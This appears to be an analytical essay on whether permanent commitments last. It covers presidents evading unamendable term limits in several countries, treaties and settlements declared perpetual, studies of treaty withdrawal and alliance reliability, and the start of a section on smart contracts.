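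On 5 September 2021 special forces under Colonel Mamady Doumbouya arrested Condé and dissolved the constitution. The junta's charter barred junta members from standing in the elections that were to end military rule. In September 2025 voters approved a new constitution without that bar, and Doumbouya won the presidency in December. Two promises about who could be president had now ended because the documents that contained them were replaced.

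The Central African Republic also changed an unamendable rule by adopting a new constitution. Its 2016 constitution barred amendments to the number and length of presidential terms. In September 2022 the Constitutional Court annulled President Faustin-Archange Touadéra's decree setting up a committee to write a new constitution. The government then removed the Court's president, Danièle Darlan, and a referendum in July 2023 approved a constitution with seven-year terms and no limit on their number. Touadéra won a third term in December 2025.

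Replacing a constitution is considered risky for a president. Versteeg and colleagues argue that presidents rarely call a constituent assembly only to escape a term limit, because an elected assembly may reopen everything else. Zimbabwe's new constitution, written under Robert Mugabe, introduced term limits. The four African presidents reduced the risk by having appointees draft the text and offering voters only a yes or no.

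Andrew Friedman, in *Dead Hand Constitutionalism*, warns that when unamendable clauses in new democracies fail, they can bring the whole constitution to an early end. A president who could otherwise have amended one article replaces the entire text, including the provisions on courts and elections. Niger's constitution of 1999 and Guinea's of 2010 each lasted ten years, about half the usual lifespan.

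### El Salvador: judges first, then the amending rule

El Salvador's constitution of 1983 treated alternation in the presidency as essential to the political system. Article 88 declared insurrection a duty if anyone violated this principle, and Article 248 barred amendment of the provisions on alternation. The constitution also disqualified anyone who had been president for more than six months in the "immediately preceding" term. In 2014 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court held that a former president had to wait ten years before standing again.

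Nayib Bukele, elected in 2019, was very popular, and his party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats in the Legislative Assembly in early 2021. On 1 May, its first day, the new Assembly dismissed and replaced all five judges of the Constitutional Chamber. In September the new judges decided that a sitting president could run for a second consecutive term. They held that the ban concerned the term before the current one, which for the 2024 election was 2014 to 2019, when Bukele had not been president. He only had to take leave for the last six months of his term. He did so, and won in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote.

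This interpretation was not enough to allow a third term, and amending the constitution was slow. One Assembly had to approve an amendment, and the next elected Assembly had to ratify it by a two-thirds vote. The outgoing Assembly approved a change to this rule in April 2024, days before its term ended, and the new one ratified it in January 2025. After that, three-quarters of the deputies could amend the constitution within a single Assembly. Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of the 60 seats.

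On 31 July 2025 the Assembly voted by 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election. The same package lengthened presidential terms from five years to six, abolished the run-off and moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027. The deputies introduced, debated and ratified all of it within hours.

Critics objected that no procedure could amend the requirement of alternation in the presidency. Bukele's supporters answered that alternation means voters can replace a president, and that they remain free to do so. That reading leaves the clause with no effect, because the 1983 text had required a president to leave even when voters wanted him to stay. No independent court remained to decide which side was right.

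El Salvador's leaders used two of the usual routes in sequence, reinterpretation in 2021 and a two-step amendment in 2024–25. They amended the amending rule under the old procedure, with an election between the two votes. This procedure protects a rule only if the election might change the result, and it gave no protection here because the same party dominated both Assemblies.

Egypt reached a similar result without dismissing judges. Its 2014 constitution limited presidents to two four-year terms and forbade amending the provisions on presidential re-election except to add guarantees. In 2019 parliament and voters approved amendments that lengthened terms to six years, extended President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's current term and let him run once more. Supporters argued that the ban covered the number of terms, not their length. That argument does not account for the exception allowing Sisi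 a third term, which he won in December 2023.

### The Democratic Republic of Congo and Article 220

A president can also hollow out a term limit by leaving the text alone and failing to hold the election. Article 70 of the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2006 constitution allows a president two five-year terms. Article 220 forbids amending the number and length of those terms, the republican form of the state, universal suffrage, political pluralism or the independence of judges.

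Joseph Kabila's second elected term ended on 19 December 2016. In January 2015 his government had proposed an electoral law that would have delayed the next vote until after a national census. Protests followed, police killed dozens of people, and parliament dropped the provision. The electoral commission then said it could not update the voter rolls in time. In May 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that Kabila could remain until an elected successor took office.

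On the last day of 2016, Catholic bishops brokered an agreement that ruled out both a third term for Kabila and an attempt to amend the constitution. Elections were due within a year but took place only on 30 December 2018. Kabila did not stand, and his chosen candidate came third. Kabila left office in January 2019, two years late, and the opposition politician Félix Tshisekedi succeeded him. Election data collected by Church observers suggested that another opposition candidate, Martin Fayulu, had won, and many Congolese suspected a deal between Kabila and Tshisekedi.

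Tshisekedi now faces the same limit. He won re-election in December 2023, so his second term ends in January 2029. In October 2024 he called the constitution outdated and promised a commission to draft another. His supporters argue that Article 220 restricts only amendments, and that the people may adopt a new constitution whenever they like. His opponents, among them Kabila, Fayulu and the Catholic bishops, reply that the constitution has no procedure for replacing it and that the real aim is a third term. Early in 2025 the Rwandan-backed M23 rebels captured the eastern cities of Goma and Bukavu, and the plan lost momentum. By the end of that year the government had published no draft and set no date for a referendum, and Article 220 was unchanged.

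### Presidents who left on time

Senegal provides the clearest case of an unamendable clause stopping a term extension. President Macky Sall's second term was to end on 2 April 2024. On 3 February, three weeks before the presidential election, he called it off. Two days later gendarmes removed opposition deputies from the chamber, and the rest voted 105 to 1 to hold the election in December and keep Sall in office until then. On 15 February the Constitutional Council annulled both decisions. It relied partly on Article 103 of the constitution, which bars amendments to the length of the president's term, and concluded that parliament could not prolong it. Voters elected the opposition candidate Bassirou Diomaye Faye on 24 March, and Sall left office on the day his term expired.

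The clause gave the Council a precise rule to apply, but the circumstances also favoured the Council. Much of the public opposed the delay, and so did foreign governments. Sall had already announced in July 2023, after deadly protests, that he would not seek a third term, so defying the Council would have gained him only some extra months in office.

Mauritania's constitution makes the presidential term limit unamendable, and since 2006 each new president has also sworn not to support, directly or indirectly, any initiative to change the rules on the length and renewal of the term. The oath resembles the one that New Jersey required of its legislators in 1776. Members of President Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz's party petitioned for an amendment near the end of his second term, but he stepped aside in 2019 for an ally, Mohamed Ould Ghazouani. Leaving office exposed Abdel Aziz to prosecution, and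 a court convicted him of corruption in 2023.

Guatemala bans presidential re-election entirely, bars a president's close relatives from running to succeed him, and makes both rules unamendable. In 2011 Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom so that she could run, but the Constitutional Court still rejected her candidacy. No Guatemalan president has served a second term since the constitution took effect in 1986.

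### How often term-limit evasion succeeds

Versteeg and colleagues surveyed every country that had a presidential term limit in its constitution at any time after 2000. They found 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's last permitted term was due to end by August 2018. They counted an attempt to stay in office if the president took a formal step, such as introducing an amendment, or made informal moves serious enough to cause unrest. There were 60 attempts, about a quarter of the cases. They report that about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and that outside the strongest democracies about half did. The overall share is a third rather than a quarter presumably because it excludes leaders who left office early.

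None of the 60 attempts to stay past a term limit involved ignoring the constitution outright, although an earlier study had found nine leaders who did so between 1870 and 1993. Versteeg and colleagues attribute this partly to the clarity of term limits, which makes simply staying on an obvious violation that opponents can protest against. Leaders who had first gained power in democratic elections made 46 of the attempts.

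| Main route | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| New constitution, with the count of terms restarted | 5 | 5 |
| Court ruling or legal reinterpretation | 6 | 5 |
| Placeholder successor | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| All routes | 60 | 40 |

Attempts to amend presidential term limits failed most often when presidents sought small changes. All 16 attempts to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this reflects the presidents more than the proposals, since only dominant leaders dare to seek abolition. In Rwanda, changing the presidential term required a three-quarters vote in each chamber of parliament and a referendum. Paul Kagame's supporters won both in 2015, the referendum with 98 percent of the vote, and he can now stay in office until 2034.

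Strict amendment requirements can also protect bad rules. Togo's ruling party removed the presidential term limit in 2002, and an attempt to restore it stalled in 2017 because amendments needed the votes of four-fifths of parliament.

Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 failed amendments. Malawi's president Bakili Muluzi came within three votes of abolishing the presidential term limit in 2002, but churches, students, business leaders and some of his own deputies then united against him, and a second, milder bill died in committee. In Burkina Faso in 2014, tens of thousands of people protested against Blaise Compaoré's amendment, and some of them burned the parliament building. The army forced him to resign after 27 years in power. Protesters also set fire to Paraguay's congress in 2017, and President Horacio Cartes gave up his plan to run again. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's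 own party turned against the amendment.

Colombia's court was the only one in the survey to stop a president's attempt to get around a term limit. Judges helped the president in about 30 percent of the successful attempts, for example by agreeing that a new constitution had restarted the count of terms. In 2024, Senegal's court became the second to enforce a limit.

The number of leaders who succeeded in evading term limits depends on how researchers define success. Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade argued that the 2001 constitution had reset his term count, and judges let him stand in 2012, but voters rejected him. Versteeg and colleagues record his strategy as successful because he got onto the ballot, but the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) lists Senegal as having kept its limit in 2012.

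According to a June 2024 update by the Africa Center, a research institute within the United States defence department, 18 of Africa's 54 countries were upholding a two-term limit, which had survived challenges in Zambia, Malawi, Senegal and Benin. Leaders in 14 countries had evaded a limit, and another eight countries had suffered coups since 2015 that suspended or disrupted the constitution. Eight had no limit, and in the remaining six no president had yet reached it. Leaders who had evaded limits had been in office for a median of 16 years, compared with an average of five for leaders in countries that upheld them.

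According to the same figures, leaders had already evaded term limits in five of the eight countries that had coups, including Guinea. The Africa Center concludes that one breach encourages another. Evasion and coups could also have a common cause, since ten of the 14 leaders who evaded limits had come to power through a coup, civil conflict or military support.

### Did unamendable limits do better?

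The totals from Versteeg and colleagues mix unamendable term limits with ordinary ones. Radujko addresses the unamendable ones directly and notes that many attempts to get past them in Francophone Africa succeeded, so bans on amendment may give a false sense of security. The nine disputes over unamendable limits described here allow a rough comparison. They took place in Niger, Guatemala, Congo-Brazzaville, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Egypt, Guinea, El Salvador, the Central African Republic and Senegal. The president got past the limit in six of them, though soldiers soon removed two of those presidents. In a seventh, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kabila gained two years. Counting that case and adding Honduras would make it eight out of ten.

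Worldwide, two-thirds of attempts succeeded, so there is no sign that a ban helps once a leader has decided to stay. But this isn't a random sample, because evasions attract more attention than departures. It also leaves out presidents whom a ban may have deterred from trying, such as Issoufou in 2021. Countries also tend to adopt these bans after long personal rule, when the bans are more likely to fail anyway.

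Bans on amending term limits do seem to change how presidents try to escape them. In the worldwide survey, two-thirds of attempts began with an amendment, and amendments failed in 15 of 40 cases. They often need votes from other parties, as Muluzi's did, and they leave time for the president's own allies to desert him. Of the nine presidents or would-be successors who faced an unamendable limit, only Egypt's relied on an amendment alone. Four replaced the constitution through a referendum on a text their governments had prepared. This avoids a hostile parliament, and in the survey a new constitution had always restarted the count of terms. An unamendable limit may therefore push a determined president from amendment to replacement, which is less likely to fail. Alternatively, it may be that only strong presidents attempt replacement, and they would have won an amendment too.

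The clause reliably makes a violation more conspicuous. Tandja had to dissolve a parliament and replace a court to get his referendum, and the Front in Guinea could organise around a single article that everyone understood. Months of resistance followed in both countries, but the presidency ended in a military coup. Amendable term limits also served as a rallying point in Malawi, Paraguay and Burkina Faso, so the clarity of the rule probably matters more than the ban on amending it. Burkina Faso made its limit unamendable in 2015, after the uprising, and lost it in the coups of 2022.

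Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, propose a softer limit that bars consecutive terms but lets a former president return later. They argue that leaders are more likely to obey a limit if they can come back, and that other parties can grow stronger in the meantime. In Russia, Vladimir Putin kept power under such a rule by serving as prime minister from 2008 to 2012 while his ally Dmitry Medvedev was president, and then returned to the presidency. El Salvador is a harder case for the proposal, because Bukele sought another term without waiting, even though the constitution had let former presidents return after ten years.

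## What became of treaties and settlements declared perpetual?

Four of the sixteen perpetual commitments in the table below are still in force. Of the other twelve, five ended when one side broke them, three when a lawmaker repealed them, three when the parties agreed to end them, and one when its members adopted a new constitution. The sixteen include treaties between states, promises that rulers or assemblies made to their own people, unions, and cessions of territory.

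| Commitment | Wording | Start | End | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine–Persian peace | "endless peace" | 532 | 540 | breach |
| Anglo-Portuguese alliance | "perpetual friendships, unions, alliances" | 1373 | in force | |
| Anglo-Scottish peace | "perpetual peace" | 1502 | 1513 | breach |
| Franco-Swiss peace | "perpetual peace" | 1516 | 1798 | breach |
| Edict of Nantes, toleration of French Protestants | "perpetual and irrevocable" | 1598 | 1685 | repeal |
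| Holland's abolition of the stadtholder's office | "perpetual edict" | 1667 | 1672 | repeal |
| Union of England and Scotland | "for ever after" | 1707 | in force | |
| Spain's cession of Gibraltar to Britain | "for ever" | 1713 | in force | |
| Spain's cession of Minorca to Britain | "for ever" | 1713 | 1783 | consent, after conquest |
| American Articles of Confederation | "the Union shall be perpetual" | 1781 | 1789 | replacement |
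| Established Anglican church in Ireland | "for ever" | 1801 | 1871 | repeal |
| Swiss neutrality | "perpetual neutrality" | 1815 | in force | |
| Belgian neutrality | "perpetually neutral" | 1839 | 1914 | breach |
| China's cession of Hong Kong Island to Britain | "in perpetuity" | 1842 | 1997 | consent |
| Fort Laramie treaty, Sioux reservation | "permanent home" | 1868 | 1877 | breach |
| Panama Canal Zone | "in perpetuity" | 1903 | 1979 | consent |

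Treaties and edicts are dated by signature, and the unions and the Articles by the year they took effect. The six ways out do not include repeal, because they are for people whom a commitment legally binds. A king or parliament with unlimited lawmaking power can cancel its own promise, or a predecessor's, by making another law.

Five of the twelve failed commitments ended within twelve years, and the other seven lasted at least 70 years. Like the earliest eternity clauses, these are the cases historians remember, so the survival rate of four in sixteen is not a reliable estimate for perpetual commitments in general.

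### What "perpetual" meant in a peace treaty

Britain and France promised each other a "universal and perpetual peace" at Rijswijk in September 1697, but Britain declared war in May 1702. They used the same words when they made peace again at Utrecht in 1713. According to a post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, European diplomats routinely wrote "perpetual" into peace treaties because it had a legal meaning.

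Lawyers distinguished a perpetual peace from a truce. A truce only suspended a war, sometimes for decades, and either side could resume fighting when it expired without breaking its word. A perpetual peace ended the war and settled the disputes behind it, or at least bound the parties never to fight over them again, but they could still go to war over something new. The Italian jurist Baldus de Ubaldis reached this conclusion in the fourteenth century. Governments that went back to war therefore claimed either that the enemy had violated the peace or that they had a new cause. In 1702 the Dutch listed France's breaches of the 1697 Treaty of Rijswijk, while Britain cited later events.

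On this understanding, a later war did not by itself break a perpetual peace, so counting every such war as a broken promise exaggerates the failures. But rulers could almost always find a new grievance, which made the exception so wide that the promise restrained few who wanted to fight.

Rulers also declared peace within a state perpetual. The Perpetual Peace of 1495, which outlawed private feuds in the Holy Roman Empire, followed a long series of time-limited agreements, according to De Gruyter's *The Invention of Modern Peacemaking*. The peace remained imperial law until the empire dissolved in 1806.

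The two shortest-lived peaces in the table fit the pattern of blaming the other side. In 532 the Byzantine emperor Justinian bought the "endless peace" with 11,000 pounds of gold. Eight years later, after accusing Justinian of breaking the treaty first, the Persian king Khosrow I invaded Syria and sacked Antioch. The pope could excommunicate a king who violated the Anglo-Scottish treaty of 1502. In 1513 Henry VIII attacked France, with which Scotland had a much older alliance, and James IV of Scotland invaded England. James was excommunicated and died at the battle of Flodden. His marriage to Henry's sister Margaret, which accompanied the treaty, had more lasting effects than the peace, because through her their great-grandson inherited the English throne in 1603.

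### Breach: the Black Hills

In April 1868, after a war that the United States Army had not won, American commissioners signed a treaty at Fort Laramie with the Lakota and other Sioux nations. The government set aside all of what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". Under Article 12, no later cession of this land was valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

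In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, which lay inside the reservation. Miners moved in, and the government tried to buy the hills. When the Sioux refused, President Ulysses Grant quietly stopped using troops to keep the miners out. War followed in 1876, and the Lakota and their allies destroyed Custer's force at the Little Bighorn in June. That August, Congress declared that the Sioux, many of whom now depended on government rations, would receive no more food until they gave up the hills. Commissioners collected the signatures of about one man in ten, far below the three-quarters the treaty required. Congress enacted the cession anyway on 28 February 1877.

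The Sioux could not sue over this until Congress passed a special act in 1920, and they lost in 1942. Judges rejected a second attempt in the 1970s because of that ruling, although they described the government's conduct as a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress then told the courts to disregard the 1942 ruling and decide the case again.

On 30 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux by eight votes to one. The majority held that Congress had taken property and must pay for it, but did not hold the 1877 statute invalid. It left standing the Court's 1903 decision in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress may break a treaty with an Indian nation by passing a law. The government could have avoided payment by showing that it had made a good-faith effort to give the Sioux the full value of the land in another form. The majority found that the rations did not qualify,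 because Congress had offered them to people who could no longer live by hunting and had not tried to match the value of the hills. The award was $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus a century of interest, which brought the total above $100 million.

The Sioux nations have refused the money, because accepting it would mean accepting the loss of the land. With further interest, the fund has grown to more than a billion dollars. The courts enforced the commitment only by awarding compensation, 103 years after the breach.

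In 1839 Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia recognised Belgium as an independent and "perpetually neutral" state and guaranteed that status. On 4 August 1914 Germany, Prussia's successor, sent its army through Belgium to reach France. The German chancellor admitted to parliament that the invasion violated international law, and according to the British ambassador he dismissed the treaty as a "scrap of paper". Britain declared war the same day, giving the guarantee as its reason. Belgium regained its independence after four years of occupation, but gave up its neutrality because it had failed to protect the country.

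Switzerland had received almost the same promise from most of the same powers in 1815, and its neutrality has survived two world wars. The difference came from the two countries' circumstances, not the wording. The easiest route for an army from Germany to Paris ran through Belgium, while the Swiss had mountains, a large militia and neighbours who each preferred a neutral country on that flank. France had made an earlier promise of perpetual peace to the Swiss in 1516. It kept the peace for more than 280 years, but in 1798, when those conditions did not hold, it invaded and helped to set up the Helvetic Republic.

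### Repeal: the church that was to remain for ever

The Acts of Union joined Ireland to Great Britain on 1 January 1801 and merged the two countries' Anglican churches. Article 5 provided that the doctrine and government of the united church should remain in force "for ever", and called the preservation of the established church "an essential and fundamental part of the Union". This was a concession to Ireland's Protestant minority, whose parliament in Dublin was voting to abolish itself.

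The Church of Ireland had official status and large revenues, but in the 1861 census only about one in eight people in Ireland belonged to it, while more than three-quarters were Catholic. William Gladstone's Liberals promised to disestablish it and won the 1868 general election, taking more than three-fifths of the Irish seats. The Irish Church Act became law on 26 July 1869 and took effect at the start of 1871. It ended the church's official status, took over most of its property and compensated the clergy.

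Opponents argued that the Parliament in London owed its existence to the Acts of Union, so it could not abolish a condition on which one of the two old parliaments had agreed to create it. They added that Queen Victoria had sworn at her coronation to preserve the church. In 1872 an English clergyman, Canon Selwyn, tried to have a court decide whether her approval of the Act was lawful. The judges replied that no court in the country could question the validity of an act of Parliament.

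The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey later used the case to show that one sovereign legislature cannot bind another. In Hart's terms, Parliament's power is continuing. Some Scottish lawyers disagree. In 1953 Lord Cooper, Scotland's most senior judge, called unlimited parliamentary sovereignty a distinctively English principle and saw no reason why the Parliament created in 1707 should have inherited it from England's. Courts have not acted on this view. In February 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament's Brexit legislation had modified another article of the Irish union, which promised equal terms of trade.

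Most of Ireland's representatives in Parliament voted for the 1869 Act, so it could also be read as release by consent. But the promise was meant to protect a minority from that majority, and the minority no longer had a legislature that could refuse. The union itself, also meant to last "for ever", ended for most of Ireland in 1922 after a guerrilla war. The Scottish union survived a 2014 referendum, in which 55 percent voted to stay.

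Absolute monarchs had the same freedom as the Parliament in London. Henry IV of France ended decades of religious war in 1598 with the Edict of Nantes, which allowed Protestants to worship in specified places and hold public office. In French legal usage, "perpetual and irrevocable" meant that a law had no end date and that only a law of equal rank could cancel it. Henry put the more dangerous concession, royal pay for Protestant garrisons, in a separate document with a term of only eight years. His son Louis XIII ended the garrisons in 1629.

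Louis XIV weakened what remained of the Edict of Nantes before revoking it. From the 1660s his officials banned whatever the edict did not expressly allow and had hundreds of Protestant churches demolished. From 1681 the government billeted soldiers in Protestant homes until the residents converted. In October 1685 the king revoked the edict, on the grounds that most Protestants had become Catholics and no longer needed it. About 200,000 people fled the country. Louis XIV called the new edict "perpetual and irrevocable" too, but in 1787 Louis XVI partly reversed it by giving non-Catholics civil status.

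Holland's Perpetual Edict lasted the shortest time of any commitment in the table. The provincial assembly, led by Johan de Witt, passed it in August 1667 to abolish the office of stadtholder and keep the young William of Orange from taking the powers his father had held. French armies overran much of the Dutch Republic in June 1672, and crowds demanded that William take power. The assembly repealed the edict in July and appointed him stadtholder. A mob murdered de Witt and his brother the next month. The assembly had meant the edict to withstand such a demand, but only the assembly could enforce it.

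### Release by consent: Panama

Panama broke away from Colombia on 3 November 1903 while American warships kept Colombian troops from intervening. Fifteen days later the American secretary of state, John Hay, signed a canal treaty with Panama's envoy, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, a French engineer who had invested in an earlier, failed canal company. A delegation from Panama arrived in Washington too late to take part. The treaty granted the United States the use and control of a strip ten miles wide "in perpetuity", with all the powers it would have "if it were the sovereign". Panama received $10 million and, from the tenth year, $250,000 a year.

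Panamanian governments objected to the terms almost from the start. The two countries revised the treaty in 1936, when the United States gave up its right to intervene in Panama, and in 1955, when it raised the annual payment. Neither revision changed the words "in perpetuity". In January 1964 a dispute over whether Panama's flag could fly at a school in the Zone led to riots in which about 20 Panamanians and four American soldiers died. Panama broke off diplomatic relations, and by December President Lyndon Johnson had agreed to negotiate a new treaty.

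After thirteen years of negotiations, President Jimmy Carter and Panama's military ruler, Omar Torrijos, signed two treaties on 7 September 1977. One abolished the Canal Zone and provided for Panama to take over the canal at the end of 1999. The other declared the canal permanently neutral. Panamanians approved the treaties by about two to one in a plebiscite that October. The United States Senate approved each by 68 votes to 32, one more than it needed.

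Ronald Reagan, then preparing to run for president, opposed the treaties, arguing that the United States had bought the canal and owned it. American military leaders supported them because soldiers could not easily protect locks and dams from sabotage by a hostile population. This was legally the simplest kind of exit, but the United States, the stronger party, had refused it for six decades and consented only when keeping the Zone had become harder than leaving it. The neutrality treaty has no end date, so the parties replaced one permanent commitment with another. That treaty lets the United States use force to keep the canal open, but President Donald Trump went much further in his inaugural address in January 2025, saying that the United States was taking the canal back.

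Britain gave up the parts of Hong Kong it held in perpetuity because its lease on the rest was due to expire. China ceded Hong Kong Island in 1842, after losing the First Opium War, and the tip of the Kowloon peninsula in 1860. In 1898 Britain leased the New Territories, which made up most of the colony's land, for 99 years. By the early 1980s the colony could not function without them. Margaret Thatcher at first insisted that the two cessions were legally valid, but China refused to discuss continued British rule in any part of the territory. In December 1984 the two governments agreed that Britain would hand over all of it on 1 July 1997, and China promised to leave Hong Kong's economic and social system unchanged for 50 years. In 2017 China's foreign ministry called the agreement a historical document without practical significance, and in 2020 China imposed a national security law that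 Britain regards as a breach of the agreement.

### Survival: the Anglo-Portuguese alliance

The oldest alliance still in force, between Portugal and England, followed a failed one. In July 1372 Ferdinand I of Portugal allied himself with John of Gaunt, a son of Edward III of England who claimed the throne of neighbouring Castile. Castile's actual king, Henry of Trastámara, invaded Portugal and besieged Lisbon, and in March 1373 Ferdinand had to renounce John. Jenny Benham, a historian of medieval treaties, points out in History Today's *England and Portugal* that the document he signed named John of Gaunt but not the king of England. Less than three months later Ferdinand allied himself with Edward, without technically breaking his word to Castile.

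The English sealed their treaty of alliance with Portugal on 16 June 1373 at St Paul's Cathedral, according to the British Army's *The oldest diplomatic alliance in the world celebrated with joint military parade*. Its first article promised "perpetual friendships" and bound each side to be "friends to friends and enemies to enemies", by land and sea. On 9 May 1386, Richard II renewed it in the Treaty of Windsor, the subject of *History's Unparalleled Alliance* (2016), a British government history post. The 1386 treaty combined military aid with the trading rights that English kings had granted Portuguese merchants since the twelfth century.

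The alliance then lapsed in practice for 60 years. From 1580 to 1640 the king of Spain also ruled Portugal, and the Spanish Armada sailed against England from Lisbon in 1588. After Portugal regained its independence, the two countries renewed the alliance repeatedly, starting in the 1640s. They interpreted it differently in almost every later war:

- *Seven Years' War, 1762*: Spain and France invaded Portugal because it would not close its ports to the British, and Britain sent troops to defend it.
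- *Napoleonic Wars*: Britain escorted the Portuguese royal family to Brazil in 1807 and fought the French in Portugal from the following year.
- *Boer War, 1899*: Portugal secretly promised not to declare itself neutral and to stop arms from reaching the Boers through Mozambique.
- *First World War*: in 1914 Britain asked Portugal to stay out of the fighting but not to declare neutrality. In 1916 it asked Portugal to seize the German ships in its ports, and Germany declared war.
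- *Second World War*: Portugal stayed neutral with Britain's agreement, and in 1943 let it use bases in the Azores.
- *Goa, 1961*: India invaded Portugal's colony, and Britain refused to fight a fellow member of the Commonwealth.
- *Falklands War, 1982*: Portugal cited the alliance and offered Britain the Azores within 24 hours, according to LBMA's *Great Britain and Portugal*, an article from the London bullion market's trade association.

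Read literally, the promise Britain and Portugal had made in 1373 to be "enemies to enemies" would have put Portugal at war with Germany in 1939. Neither government wanted that, since a Portuguese declaration of war might have drawn in Spain on the German side. Winston Churchill announced the Azores agreement to the House of Commons on 12 October 1943, and the parliamentary record, Hansard (1943), shows that he took care to fit it to the old text. He read out the article of 1373, then explained that Portugal would remain neutral on the European mainland, that the agreement was temporary and that British forces would leave the islands when the fighting ended. He also said the commitment had lasted "over 600 years", although it was 570 years old. The next day the Wairarapa Times-Age (1943), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that many of the ancient clauses had become obsolete and that only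 the general duty of mutual assistance still applied.

The alliance did not always stop its members from acting against each other. In 1890 Britain threatened to break off relations with Portugal unless it withdrew its forces from territory that both countries wanted between Angola and Mozambique, and Portugal gave way. In 1898 Britain secretly agreed with Germany on how to divide Portugal's colonies if Portugal defaulted on its debts. A year later Britain reaffirmed the old treaties in a secret declaration because it needed Portugal's help against the Boers.

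Benham thinks the promises lasted because they were "usefully vague". Each side could make other, more precise alliances without contradicting this one, and the two could adjust their relationship at each renewal. Each renewal also gave Portugal English confirmation of its independence from Castile and later from Spain. In 2022 the two governments added a joint declaration on defending democracy, human rights and free trade.

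The alliance counts as kept because its text is still in force and both governments invoke it, but it has lasted partly because each generation chose what the text required. The treaty article on Gibraltar has also been applied selectively. Spain ceded the territory "for ever" in 1713, and Britain still holds it, having withstood sieges in 1727 and from 1779 to 1783. But Britain has long ignored the same article's ban on Jews and Muslims living there. The next article also ceded Minorca for ever, but a Spanish and French force captured the island in 1782, and Britain gave it back in the peace treaty a year later.

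### How often states leave treaties

Helfer (2005) provides the best count of treaty exits, compiled from notices of denunciation and withdrawal from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. There were 1,547 exits and 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 times a state joined a treaty. Since 1975, a state had left a multilateral treaty every ten days on average. The exits clustered in a few agreements, and states had left only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945. Older treaties were more likely to have lost members. Of the 265 concluded in the first five years after the war, 37 (14 percent) had lost at least one.

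In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits came to between 0.5 and 1.3 percent of all ratifications to date. That is at most about 0.3 percent a year, less than a tenth of the 3.6 percent estimated earlier for constitutions. The comparison is rough, because Helfer's figures count only formal notices, and a treaty can fall out of use without any state leaving it. The figures also include many exits that don't reflect a broken commitment. Some governments withdraw from obsolete treaties, and states that ratify an updated labour or shipping convention often leave the old version automatically.

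These figures are weak evidence about perpetual treaties. Helfer left out every treaty that forbids withdrawal or has no exit clause, which excludes almost every treaty meant to last for ever. He also left out treaties between two states, where he reports that exits are much more common. Most of the treaties in the table above had two parties.

His explanation of why states write exit clauses is relevant to permanence. An easy exit encourages more states to join and to promise more, because they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also makes them more likely to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and discourages their partners from investing in a treaty that may not last. If exit is too hard, states may refuse to sign, or sign and then violate the treaty when it becomes more burdensome. Radhabinod Pal had made a similar point to the International Law Commission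 in 1963.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a time limit can make a promise more reliable. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, dating from 1925 to 2004, she found that the parties had designed more than half to end. Many finite agreements led to another on the same subject. Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided the export market among producing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept a quota for a few years because they would bargain again afterwards. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in the agreement of 1983.

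Koremenos also warns that a permanent promise is not necessarily a demanding one. She argues that states often accept indefinite human rights treaties because the terms are vague enough to require little change. The coffee agreements required much more of governments, for less time. The Anglo-Portuguese alliance supports her argument, since its vagueness helped it survive. The Canal Zone is a counterexample. Its perpetual grant was precise and burdensome for Panama but lasted 76 years, though this depended more on American power than on Panama's willingness. Her sample covers trade, finance, the environment, human rights and security, where conditions change quickly, so it is weaker evidence about territorial cessions and boundaries, which governments usually want to settle once.

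### Alliances in war

War tests an alliance more directly than a denunciation does, because a government must decide whether to fight. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds reported that states kept their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 1816–2003 and put the rate at 50 percent. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) estimates that, over two centuries, members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in war and violated about a third.

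The estimates differ partly because researchers define a case differently. If one of five allies does not join the war, a researcher can record either one violated alliance or four members who kept their commitment and one who broke it. Both recent studies find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, but Chiba and colleagues attribute the low figure for multilateral alliances in that period to a small number of closely related cases.

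The alliances tested by war are also unrepresentative. Attackers often avoid countries whose allies they expect to fight, so the most credible commitments may never enter the data. Governments would therefore probably honour their alliances more often than any of these estimates suggest. Allies can preserve an alliance by agreeing that it does not apply in a particular case. Portugal's neutrality in 1939 would look like a broken promise to someone who read only the 1373 treaty, but Britain had agreed to it.

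No one appears to have published a study that samples perpetual treaties specifically. Some of the material for one is in FriVer+, a digital corpus of premodern European peace treaties that grew out of a research project in Mainz. A historian could pick out every treaty in it that promises a perpetual peace, record when the same parties next went to war, and note whether they cited an old dispute or a new one. Long truces would make a useful comparison. If they lasted as long on average as perpetual peaces, the word "perpetual" probably did little to keep rulers from fighting.

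## Has a commitment enforced by machines ever proved permanent?

No machine-enforced commitment is old enough to have proved permanent. The best candidates are smart contracts, programs that run as written on a shared ledger. Ethereum, the network that made them common, opened in July 2015, so its oldest contracts have lasted 11 years, while the median national constitution lasts 19 years. Since then, Ethereum's users have overridden the result of one famous contract, and the United States government has failed to shut down another. Developers have built many others to be changeable.

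### How a smart contract works

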